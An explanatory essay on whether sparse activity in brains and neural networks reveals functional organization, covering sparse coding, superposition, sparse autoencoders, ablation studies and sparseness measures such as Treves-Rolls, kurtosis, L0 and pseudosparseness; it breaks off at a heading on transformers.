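# What Sparse Activity Reveals About Functional Organization in Brains and Neural Networks

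## Sparse activity and functional organization: the two ideas and the question between them

Activity is sparse when only a small share of a system's elements respond at any one moment. Neuroscientists see sparse activity in many parts of the brain, and AI researchers see it in artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical systems behind today's language models. A system's functional organization is which parts do what and how those parts depend on one another.

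If only a few brain cells respond to faces, the brain might have a part for faces, and if only a few artificial neurons respond to French, the network might have a part for French. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, have a practical reason to ask whether this inference from activity to organization holds. Recording which elements are active is easy, but finding out what they do can take a long series of experiments.

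### What it means for few units to be active

A biological neuron sends signals as action potentials, or spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. Parker and Newsome (1998) describe spikes as the main way neurons exchange information. Spikes look much alike, so experimenters usually count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second.

An artificial neuron computes a single number, its activation, instead of firing spikes. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A language model recomputes every activation for each token (a word or a piece of one). The neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to a running state that later layers take as input (Shone and Dunlap,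 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

"Unit" here means whatever element a researcher records from, whether a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan, containing many neurons). In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) illustrates sparse activity with a brain that encodes the image of a lion using 10 of 10,000 neurons. Those 10 neurons need not respond only to lions. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 10,000, so the same neuron can help encode a lion, a teapot and a vast number of other things. If each neuron represented only one thing, 10,000 neurons could represent only 10,000 things.

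Researchers use "sparseness" to mean two things. Population sparseness is how few units respond to a given input, while lifetime sparseness is how few inputs a given unit responds to.

Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so hardly any activation is exactly zero, and the threshold for calling a neuron "active" is partly a choice. One approach is to keep the strongest activations, set the rest to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with an open Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, keeping 320 of the 4,096 available neurons in each layer limited the rise in loss, the usual measure of prediction error, to 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai then ran a version of the test on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons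 per token but a smaller share of their total, so "few" can refer to either the number or the share.

### Sparse coding, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The sparse coding hypothesis holds that a system represents each input accurately with as little activity as possible. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed five "dogmas" about sensory neurons. One was that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest active neurons. Another was that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for an event about as complex as the events that words name. These claims are separate, because an economical code could use units that mean little on their own.

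In 1996 Olshausen and Field built the economy claim into a learning algorithm. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, they gave the algorithm two goals, to preserve the information in photographs of natural scenes and to keep the code sparse. It developed detectors for edges at particular places and angles, much like simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. In *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (2004), they listed what a brain might gain from such a code: more storage in associative memory, a representation that makes the structure of natural signals explicit and is easier for later stages to read, and lower energy use. These are reasons for activity to be sparse, but they don't determine which cells do which job.

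AI researchers took up the idea because single neurons in language models often seemed to be poor units of explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they hope to find features instead. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. The direction may correspond to a single neuron or combine many. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as "one property".

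The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps a little with the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap does the most harm when the overlapping features are present together, which seldom happens if the features are rare. Sparsity therefore allows features to share neurons, which makes it harder to argue that sparse activity leads to one job per neuron.

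Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic examples, and estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in one open language model have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result covers only single moments, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

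A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of activations, **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the sum towards **x** and most of the *f*ᵢ to zero, the same two goals that Olshausen and Field set for images. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, also called latents. Because training makes the latents sparse, their sparseness alone is not a discovery about the model. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed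 of features or features are just a convenient description.

### The older dispute over localization

Localization is the claim that a system carries out a given function in a particular place, or with a particular set of units. The idea long predates recordings from single neurons, and its best-known early evidence came from brain damage. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined a patient named Leborgne, who for years had said little except "tan", though he seemed to understand much of what people said to him. After Leborgne died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. A second patient, Lelong, who could say only a few words, had damage in nearly the same place. Broca concluded that articulate speech depends on that region, now called Broca's area.

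The psychologist Karl Lashley came close to the opposite view. He trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of cortex of different sizes and from different positions, and counted the rats' errors. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that errors rose with the amount of cortex lost, while its location mattered little. He called this mass action, and used "equipotentiality" for the related idea that any part of a region can do the work of the whole. The psychologist Walter Hunter soon raised an objection that is still persuasive. A rat in a maze can use sight, touch and smell, and a larger lesion is likely to damage more of these senses. A brain with a separate place for each sense could therefore produce Lashley's result.

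By the middle of the twentieth century, physiologists could record from one cell at a time, and they found cells that respond only to particular stimuli. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) describes how researchers soon linked this evidence to localization, by assuming that specialized cells cluster in certain regions, and to the idea that cells become more specialized at each later stage of processing. The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's own grandmother, which began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. Researchers were now reasoning from what a cell responds to, rather than from what a patient or a rat could no longer do, as Broca and Lashley had.

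### Five claims that go beyond the activity

Suppose a language model has 40,000 neurons, of which a few hundred are active on any one token. A researcher runs text in twenty languages through it and finds 12 neurons that are strongly active on French and nearly silent on the other languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that real multilingual models also contain a small fraction of neurons sensitive to particular languages. The 12 neurons are selective, meaning that they respond to one kind of input and not to others. Selectivity only describes the recorded activity, but people draw at least five stronger conclusions from recordings like this one.

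1. *A unit stands for one thing.* Each of the 12 neurons would then stand for French. But a neuron might respond to accented letters, or to parliamentary debates if the French passages all came from there, or to some rare further kind of text that the researcher never tried. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found a real French neuron that also fires on French names in text that is not French, and they stress how hard it is to rule out rare extra triggers.

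2. *A function is located here.* On this claim the model handles French in these 12 neurons. Yet much of the work of continuing a French sentence may go on in neurons that are busy in every language, such as ones that track who did what to whom. The researcher looked for neurons that are silent outside French, and a search like that passes over shared neurons however much French depends on them.

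3. *The system divides into modules.* A module is, roughly, a part that one can change or remove with little effect on what the other parts do. If the 12 neurons were at exactly zero on all Spanish text, zeroing them could do Spanish no harm. It still would not follow that French is a separable part, because the 12 may take their input from neurons that Spanish needs as well, and a change there would affect both languages.

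4. *The activity is used.* Later layers would have to pick up the signal, and it would have to make a difference to the output. A signal can also be present and idle, for instance as a by-product of earlier steps. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this a separate question for research on brains and networks alike: whether a system merely represents some information or also computes with it.

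5. *The researcher knows what the unit does.* Even if the model's French collapsed without the 12 neurons, several jobs would fit. They might raise the odds of French words, or lower the odds of English ones, or settle which language an ambiguous word such as "pain" or "chat" belongs to. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, the fact that changing a unit changes the behaviour, from causal role, the particular operation that the unit performs.

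One of these claims can be true when another is false. A network may well use a neuron that represents several unrelated things, and a function can have a definite location in a system with no modules. Evidence for one claim therefore has to be checked again before it counts as evidence for another.

### Ablation as the natural test

An ablation removes or overwrites a unit's activity in an artificial network, most simply by setting the activation to zero while the rest of the network runs as usual. It is the counterpart of lesioning a brain or temporarily silencing its cells. A recording shows which activity accompanies French, while an ablation shows what happens when that activity is changed. Parker and Newsome similarly argued that a brain region's position, cell types and physiology give clues to its part in perception, but that the only direct approach is to examine what it contributes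 to a particular task.

In the invented model, the researcher would zero the 12 neurons, measure the loss on French and on the other languages, and then do the same with 12 neurons picked at random. If zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss only on French, and zeroing the random ones had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the network uses the chosen neurons. It would be weaker evidence about location and modules, and we would learn very little from it about exactly what the neurons do.

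Real ablations of this kind have given mixed results. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed single neurons that respond to a particular context and found that the loss on other kinds of text barely changed. Zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French sequences by an average of 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in a model with 6.9 billion. This may be because the larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and can distribute the same function across more of them.

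In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) masked sets of neurons in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They compared neurons chosen by an earlier method, based on how often each neuron is active in each language, with an equal number of random neurons and with neurons they chose by tracing the model's output back to the units that contributed to it. The table gives percent accuracy on a test in the language each mask was meant to damage.

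| Test language | No mask | Picked by activity | Random | Picked by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 22.3 |

The neurons picked by activity did less damage than random ones in all three languages. The selection method may be partly responsible, because it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports up to 4.9 times more damage to the target language per neuron with a method that compares the full range of activations, including negative values. The neurons that Le and Li picked by contribution did far more damage in English and Vietnamese, but not in Chinese. Masking the Vietnamese set also damaged English, which fell from 45.8 to 35.2 percent.

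## How sparseness is measured and what the number hides

Population and lifetime sparseness can both be calculated from a table in which each row is an input, each column is a unit, and each entry is how strongly that unit responded to that input. Population sparseness describes a row, and lifetime sparseness describes a column. Researchers usually average over all the rows or all the columns, which can hide large differences between inputs or between units. The average also depends on which units and inputs are in the table.

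### The Treves-Rolls measure

The best-known formula in neuroscience goes back to Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. It divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

For population sparseness, the *r*ᵢ are the responses of *n* units to one input. For lifetime sparseness, they are the responses of one unit to *n* inputs. If every response is either fully on or fully off, *a* is simply the share that are on. A low *a* therefore means high sparseness, and William Vinje and Jack Gallant turned the scale round:

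$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-1/n}$$

*S* is 0 when all *n* responses are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. Some papers omit the denominator. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst, 2012) uses 1 − *a*, which gives 0.9 instead of 1 when one unit in ten responds.

In this example, ten units receive the same ten inputs, and every response is either 1 or 0. In case A, each input activates a different unit. In case B, unit 1 responds to every input and the other nine never respond. In both cases, any single input produces one response of 1 and nine of 0. The mean response and the mean squared response are both 0.1, so *a* is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and *S* is 0.9/0.9 = 1.

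| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units active per input | 10% | 10% |
| Population sparseness | 1 | 1 |
| Lifetime sparseness of unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean correlation between responses to different inputs | −0.11 | 1 |

Population sparseness is at its maximum in both cases, but the active unit identifies the input in case A and carries no information about it in case B. The lifetime sparseness of unit 1 differs between the two cases, and so does the correlation between rows. In case A the correlation is slightly negative because a unit that is active for one input is silent for all the others. Lifetime sparseness is undefined for the nine silent units in case B because the formula gives 0/0. Dropping these units gives an average lifetime sparseness of 0, while counting them as perfectly sparse gives 0.9.

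Lifetime sparseness can also be high when many units are selective for the same thing. Willmore and colleagues trained 256 model neurons on photographs, with each neuron learning independently of the rest. Most of them came to respond to similar features, and the whole set covered only about four orientations. This redundant code had a lifetime sparseness of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for independent components analysis, a standard method that produces much more varied detectors. The redundant code had lower population sparseness, at 0.42 against 0.52, and a much higher average error in reconstructing test patterns, at 0.61 against 0.28.

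### Kurtosis

Another common measure is kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for much of the spread in a distribution. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, define the sparseness of a population's response to one stimulus as

$$K = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)^4}{(N-1)\,s^4} - 3$$

where *N* is the number of neurons, *r̄* their mean response and *s* the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 puts a bell curve at 0, so positive values mean heavier tails than a bell curve and negative values mean lighter ones. Adding the same amount to every response leaves *K* unchanged, which is not true of *S*. But *K* has no fixed maximum. One active unit in ten gives 4.3 and one in a hundred gives 94, though *S* is 1 both times.

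Kurtosis also depends heavily on the number of neurons sampled. Lehky and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys looking at natural images. The average kurtosis was 3.04 for 66 neurons from one animal, but −0.59 for populations of 10 neurons, each taken from a different recording session. V1 therefore appears sparser than a bell curve in the larger sample and less sparse in the smaller ones. Random groups of 10 from the 66 gave closely matching values, so differences between sessions don't explain the gap. Kurtosis depends on rare strong responses, and ten neurons are too few to estimate how rare and how strong those are.

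### L0 and density

The usual measures in AI are counts. L0 is the number of features active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens, and density is the share of tokens on which a given feature is active. L0 corresponds to population sparseness and density to lifetime sparseness, except that low values of L0 and density mean sparse activity. Neither measure accounts for how strongly a feature is active, so a barely active feature counts as much as a dominant one.

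L0 and density count the same filled entries in the table, so the average L0 always equals the sum of the densities. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents and an average L0 of 100. Every latent might be active on 1 percent of tokens, as in case A. Or 100 latents might be active on every token while the other 9,900 are never active (researchers call these "dead"), as in case B. Only the distribution of densities can distinguish the two.

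A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0, the number of active latents per token, in advance. The density of each latent, meaning the fraction of tokens on which it is active, is more informative because choosing *k* does not determine which latents are active.

### Pseudosparseness in monkey cortex

Case B is an extreme, but Lehky and colleagues argue that real data may be closer to it than neuroscientists have assumed. Their measure, pseudosparseness, is the mean correlation between a population's responses to different stimuli. It is 0 if each stimulus activates an unrelated set of neurons and 1 if the pattern of activity is always the same. Kurtosis does not distinguish these two extremes. In their simulation of 100 neurons, it was 1.705 whether each stimulus produced a new random pattern or every stimulus produced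 the same one.

They then calculated pseudosparseness for 12 existing data sets, or 15 counting subsets, which came from 11 monkeys and seven areas of cortex.

| Area | Stimuli | Neurons | Pseudosparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, two monkeys pooled | gratings (striped patterns) | 110 | 0.72 |
| V1, same neurons | natural images | 110 | 0.72 |
| V1, another data set | textures and shaded shapes | 24 | 0.74 |
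| V2 | gratings | 37 | 0.70 |
| MT | natural video | 45 | 0.62 |
| Perirhinal cortex | objects | 92 | 0.81 |
| Anterior inferotemporal cortex | objects | 122 | 0.64 |
| Anterior inferotemporal cortex | shapes | 85 | 0.82 |
| Lateral intraparietal cortex | shapes | 53 | 0.98 |
| Frontal eye field | shapes | 72 | 0.97 |
| Anterior inferotemporal cortex | locations | 83 | 0.94 |
| Lateral intraparietal cortex | locations | 65 | 0.59 |
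| Frontal eye field | locations | 62 | 0.94 |

No data set was close to 0. In V1, the neurons that responded most to gratings also responded most to natural images. Across neurons, the correlation between average responses to the two kinds of image was 0.99 in each of two monkeys.

To find out where such values might come from, Lehky and colleagues modeled neurons that each had a preferred stimulus, a gain and a baseline, which is a constant level of activity added to every response. Differences in baseline between neurons had the largest effect. Making all the baselines equal lowered pseudosparseness from 0.74 to 0.33. A narrow set of stimuli raised pseudosparseness, because neurons whose preferred stimuli were missing stayed near baseline. This may have inflated the values for shapes, since those experiments used only eight stimuli.

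Baselines make the result harder to interpret. If the ten units in case A have baselines of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 spikes, and each input adds 5 spikes to its own unit, the mean correlation rises from −0.11 to about 0.77, well within the range of the monkey data. Yet every input still drives a different unit, and anyone who knows the baselines can identify the input perfectly. High pseudosparseness therefore shows that high kurtosis need not come from different cells responding to different stimuli, but it doesn't show that all the stimuli drive the same cells.

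Some researchers remove baselines by subtracting each neuron's mean response over all the stimuli, but Lehky and colleagues rightly warn that this pushes pseudosparseness artificially close to zero. After the subtraction each neuron's responses sum to zero, so the population patterns must also sum to zero across the stimuli, however the cells responded. Subtracting the activity recorded before the stimulus appears would be better. In the modified case A, this brings the correlation back to −0.11. Case B has no baseline to remove, so its correlation stays at 1.

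Lehky and colleagues also argue that a population carries less information as pseudosparseness rises, and none when it reaches 1. This is reasonable as a tendency, but a correlation of 1 fixes only the shape of the pattern. The pattern's overall level could still vary from one stimulus to the next and so carry some information.

### Silent cells and thresholds

Measuring the share of active cells requires counting the inactive ones, which conventional electrodes often miss. These electrodes detect nearby cells by their spikes, so experimenters tend to record from neurons that fire often. Cells that rarely fire go unnoticed, which makes the population look less sparse than it is.

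Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, got round this with cell-attached recording, in which the tip of a glass pipette touches the cell. They searched for cells by the pipette's electrical resistance instead of by spikes, and analysed 145 neurons in awake rats. A cell had to fire only once to be included. They played tones, sweeps, noise and natural sounds, and their recordings support several quite different figures:

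- Fewer than 5 percent of neurons rose more than 20 spikes per second above baseline at any one moment. They measured in windows of 50 milliseconds, so this amounts to one extra spike.
- About 10 percent showed any statistically significant increase in a given window.
- 50 percent showed a significant change, up or down, in at least one window for at least one stimulus.

Hromádka and colleagues call their threshold of 20 spikes per second arbitrary and mention that others had used 50. Measured sparseness depends as much on the sample as on the threshold. If an electrode had missed the unresponsive half of the cells, the same strong responses would have made up nearly twice as large a share of the sample.

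Activity was sparse because half the cells didn't respond, many responses were brief, and most were small. Narrow tuning doesn't explain the sparseness, since tuning was generally broad and a few cells responded to every frequency band tested. Activity was also unevenly shared, with 16 percent of the neurons producing half of all the spikes when no sound was playing. The seven most responsive neurons had the narrow spikes typical of certain inhibitory cells, so cell type may partly explain why a minority of neurons was so active.

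Much larger samples come from two-photon imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports the responses of 1,225 neurons in one awake monkey and 982 in another to 2,250 natural images. A neuron counted as strongly active if its response was above half its own maximum. On average, an image strongly activated 6.0 neurons in the first monkey (0.49 percent) and 4.1 in the second (0.42 percent).

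This is about a tenth of the 5 percent found in rat auditory cortex, but the two figures are not comparable. They come from different species and brain areas. A threshold at half of a cell's own maximum also excludes many responses that a fixed threshold might count, and includes some that a fixed threshold would exclude, because a cell whose best response is weak still counts as strongly active when it reaches half of that. Many of the cells were too dim at rest to see, so Tang and colleagues identified cells by their responses. The 1,225 therefore exclude any cell that never lit up, so the true share could be even lower.

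Tang and colleagues had good reason to avoid the Treves-Rolls type of measure, which is very sensitive to noise and uncertain baselines in calcium imaging. If one unit responds with 10 and nine others each respond with 1, *S* is 0.74. If a researcher treats 1 as background and subtracts it from every response, *S* becomes 1.

They also report lifetime sparseness, and found that the average neuron responded strongly to 0.49 percent of the images in the first monkey and 0.41 percent in the second. These averages have to match population sparseness, because both measures divide the number of strong responses in the table by the total number of entries. The small gap in the second monkey comes from rounding. They take the match as a sign that the two go together, but the averages would also match in cases A and B, where the average unit responds to 10 percent of the inputs. We can rule out case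 B here because most of the individual neurons responded strongly to at least one image, and each typically did so for only a few.

The weaker responses were not just noise. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder, a program that guesses which image the monkey saw from the neurons' responses. With all the responses it was right 54 percent of the time in the first monkey and 38 percent in the second, where chance is 0.04 percent. The strongest 0.5 percent of responses alone gave 28 and 21 percent. That is impressive for so little data, but getting close to full accuracy took the top 30 to 40 percent. The decoder therefore found useful information in far more of the population than the headline figure of 0.5 percent suggests. (A map of "active" regions in a brain scan depends on a threshold in much the same way.)

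The decoder needed the top 0.5 percent of responses to reach half of its best accuracy when Tang and colleagues ranked responses by absolute strength, but the top 1.5 percent when they ranked each response relative to that cell's own maximum. They preferred absolute strength because it is unclear whether a receiving neuron has information about the sending neuron's maximum. It is also unclear whether the receiving neuron has information about the sender's baseline, and therefore how seriously to take raw pseudosparseness.

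### Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

SAEs have a counterpart to units that respond to almost everything, called dense latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines these as latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Training is supposed to make latents sparse, so many researchers suspected that the dense ones were artifacts of training.

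Sun and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They trained an SAE on the activations at layer 25, removed the directions of its dense latents from those activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. If density came only from the training procedure, the new SAE should have produced dense latents again. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model itself contains signals that are present much of the time.

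Most dense latents in an SAE come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why. A standard SAE doesn't allow negative values, so it cannot use one latent for a quantity that varies in both directions. When negative values are allowed, the pairs disappear. Dorrell worked out the best code for a single quantity when the penalty on activity is small. If the quantity differs from its minimum less than half the time, one latent is enough. If it does so more often, the best code splits it into two opposed latents. This fits the observation that dense latents never exceed a density of 50 percent. It also means that a signal present on nearly every token can appear as two latents that are each active on at most half of them, so the density of each latent understates how constant the signal is.

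*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same overall space of dense directions but divide it into different latents. The space therefore seems to be a property of the model, though any single dense latent may not be.

What do these signals do? Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds:

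- Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Some follow the current topic. One pair switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one document, and between healthcare and a press conference in another.
- Some lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. At least one pair of these affects how spread out the prediction is, in other words how confident the model is.
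- Some raise or lower the odds of all tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in".
- One pair per layer reconstructs most of the single direction along which the activations vary most.

The evidence for these is uneven. For position and word class, Sun and colleagues show correlations between a latent's activity and the text. For the first-letter latents, they inferred the effect from the model's output weights. For topic and confidence, they intervened on the model. Pushing it along a topic direction moved its writing towards whatever that latent had been following in the same document. An AI judge could usually recognize the resemblance to passages from that document, with only 4 percent of verdicts unclear for the casino pair. When the judge compared the writing with passages from other documents, 71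 percent were unclear. Deleting the confidence direction made the predictions less spread out, though deleting several similar latents had hardly any effect. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

A small number of dense latents can make up a noticeable part of L0. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues count 21 dense latents of the first-letter kind, which they put at 20 percent of all the dense ones. That implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of roughly 16,000. Each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they supply more than ten of the active latents on an average token. A researcher who reads the list of active latents as a description of what is special about that token will keep meeting members of the same small group. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to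 a few of many subnetworks, can likewise have experts that are active in every domain.)

Dense latents also distort scores for how interpretable an SAE is. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual score averages over randomly chosen latents, so a latent active on 40 percent of tokens counts the same as one active on one token in a million. An SAE can therefore score well even if no one can interpret much of the activity on a typical token. They explore weighting each latent by its frequency instead. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related problem with Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. An early comparison of stable and unstable latents found no difference in interpretability, because matching the two groups by frequency had put both in a high-frequency band where almost no latent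 was clearly interpretable.

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes one way to get rid of dense latents, which is to add a penalty during training. A commenter objected that if the model does have signals that are always present, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model. The deletion experiment supports this objection, at least for Gemma 2 2B.

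### What a report of sparseness has to state

"Half a percent of V1 cells are active" is not something that anyone can compare with another measurement. A usable report would give at least the following:

- Whether the figure is population or lifetime sparseness, and the exact formula, including any correction for the number of units.
- How many units there were, how the researcher found them, and whether units that never responded are in the count.
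- The rule for calling a unit active, the time window if there is one, and how the figure changes with a stricter or looser rule.
- How many inputs there were and how varied they were.
- The distribution of lifetime sparseness or density across units, because the average is the same in cases A and B.
- The mean correlation between responses to different inputs, from the raw responses and, where a recording without input exists, after subtracting that baseline.
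- For an SAE, the size of the dictionary, the activation rule, whether training fixed L0 in advance, and how many latents are dead or dense.

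## What makes activity sparse

Olshausen and Field's algorithm found edges in photographs and a sparse code for them at the same time. But sparse activity alone does not show that a brain area or a network layer has learned to split its input into meaningful parts, because other things can make activity sparse. These include the input itself, the energy that spikes use, and training a network on data that has no parts to find. Activity in SAEs is also sparse because researchers train them to be sparse.

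### The sparse coding objective

Olshausen and Field treated a patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns. Each unit *i* has a pattern φᵢ and an activity *a*ᵢ, and the algorithm looks for patterns and activities that make this cost small:

$$E = \sum_x \Big(I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i C(a_i)$$

Here *I*(*x*) is the brightness of pixel *x*. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity. *C* can be the absolute value of *a*ᵢ or a similar function, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

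Learning alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds the patterns fixed and finds the activities that minimize *E* for each patch. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps over many patches. Another rule rescales the patterns to keep the activities near a set level. Without that rule, the algorithm could double every pattern and halve every activity, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

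The patterns start as random noise and become edge detectors. An edge runs through many pixels, so one unit with the right pattern can replace many units that each cover a single pixel. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) reports similar results from SAILnet, a more lifelike network of 250 neurons that fire spikes and inhibit one another. Its neurons' receptive fields (the image patterns that drive them) agreed well with those of 250 simple cells in macaque V1.

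The shape of the receptive fields is good evidence for sparse coding as a theory of V1, because nobody built edges into either model. Sparse activity alone would have been much weaker evidence, since the penalty more or less guarantees it.

### Images and energy as causes of sparseness

In 1996 Roland Baddeley pointed out that natural images make sparse outputs hard to avoid. A filter multiplies each pixel in a patch of an image by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Even if the weights are random, as long as they sum to zero, most of the outputs will be near zero and a few will be very large. This happens because photographs contain smooth regions, such as sky, where almost any such filter gives small outputs, and busy regions, such as foliage, where it gives large ones.

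The effect can be strong. Suppose a filter's outputs follow a bell curve within each region, with a standard deviation of 1 in smooth regions and 5 in busy ones, and that smooth regions make up 90 percent of the image. The kurtosis of all the outputs together is then

$$3\,\frac{0.9 \times 1^4 + 0.1 \times 5^4}{(0.9 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2)^2} - 3 \approx 13.5$$

compared with 0 for a single bell curve. The filter hasn't found any meaningful part of the image, and its outputs are large wherever contrast is high. A kurtosis measured in V1 therefore says little until someone compares it with the kurtosis of random filters on the same images.

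Image statistics probably don't fully explain why V1 activity is sparse. Zylberberg and DeWeese cite experiments in which stimulating a larger part of the visual field made V1 responses sparser and less correlated. A fixed filter would not behave like this, because its output depends only on its own patch of the image. One suggested explanation is that V1 cells suppress one another through inhibitory neurons.

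Spikes also use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the energy supply of the human cortex may allow fewer than 1 percent of its neurons to be substantially active at once. A brain with that limit has to be sparse whether or not its cells represent anything meaningful, and raising every cell's firing threshold would be enough to make it sparse. This is compatible with sparse coding, since the penalty in the objective could reflect energy use. But energy use can explain sparse activity without the objective's accuracy term, which is the reason to expect meaningful parts.

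### Sparseness that falls during development

Pietro Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in awake young ferrets watching natural movies and found that activity became less sparse as the ferrets matured, whether they measured the share of inactive units, population sparseness or lifetime sparseness. If learning about the visual world made V1 sparse, activity should have become sparser as the animals gained experience.

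This looked like a serious problem for the sparse coding hypothesis, but Zylberberg and DeWeese showed that sparse coding models can do the same. In SAILnet, each neuron adjusts its firing threshold to keep its average firing rate at a target, and the inhibitory connections change to reduce correlations between neurons. They started one network with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and an otherwise identical network with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Activity became less sparse in the first and sparser in the second, and both ended with very similar levels of sparseness and similar, realistic receptive fields.

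They also produced both trends with Olshausen and Field's own program by changing only the strength of the initial random patterns. Weak patterns need large activities to reconstruct an image. The penalty on large activities then nearly shuts off the units that contribute least, so the network starts out very sparse and becomes less so as its patterns grow. With strong initial patterns, sparseness rises.

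The simulations show only that sparseness can decrease. Berkes and colleagues' electrodes picked up several neighbouring cells at a time, which Zylberberg and DeWeese imitated by adding up the activity of random groups of eight model neurons. Real neighbours tend to have similar receptive fields, so the size of the decrease in the model can't be compared with the decrease in ferrets. Still, the trend can't be used to determine whether the brain uses sparse coding. If sparse coding is compatible with a decrease, an increase would have been only weak evidence for it.

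The first SAILnet simulation also gives a reason to doubt that sparse activity implies meaningful parts. The network's activity was sparser when its receptive fields were still random noise than after it had learned to detect edges.

### Sparse activations in transformers

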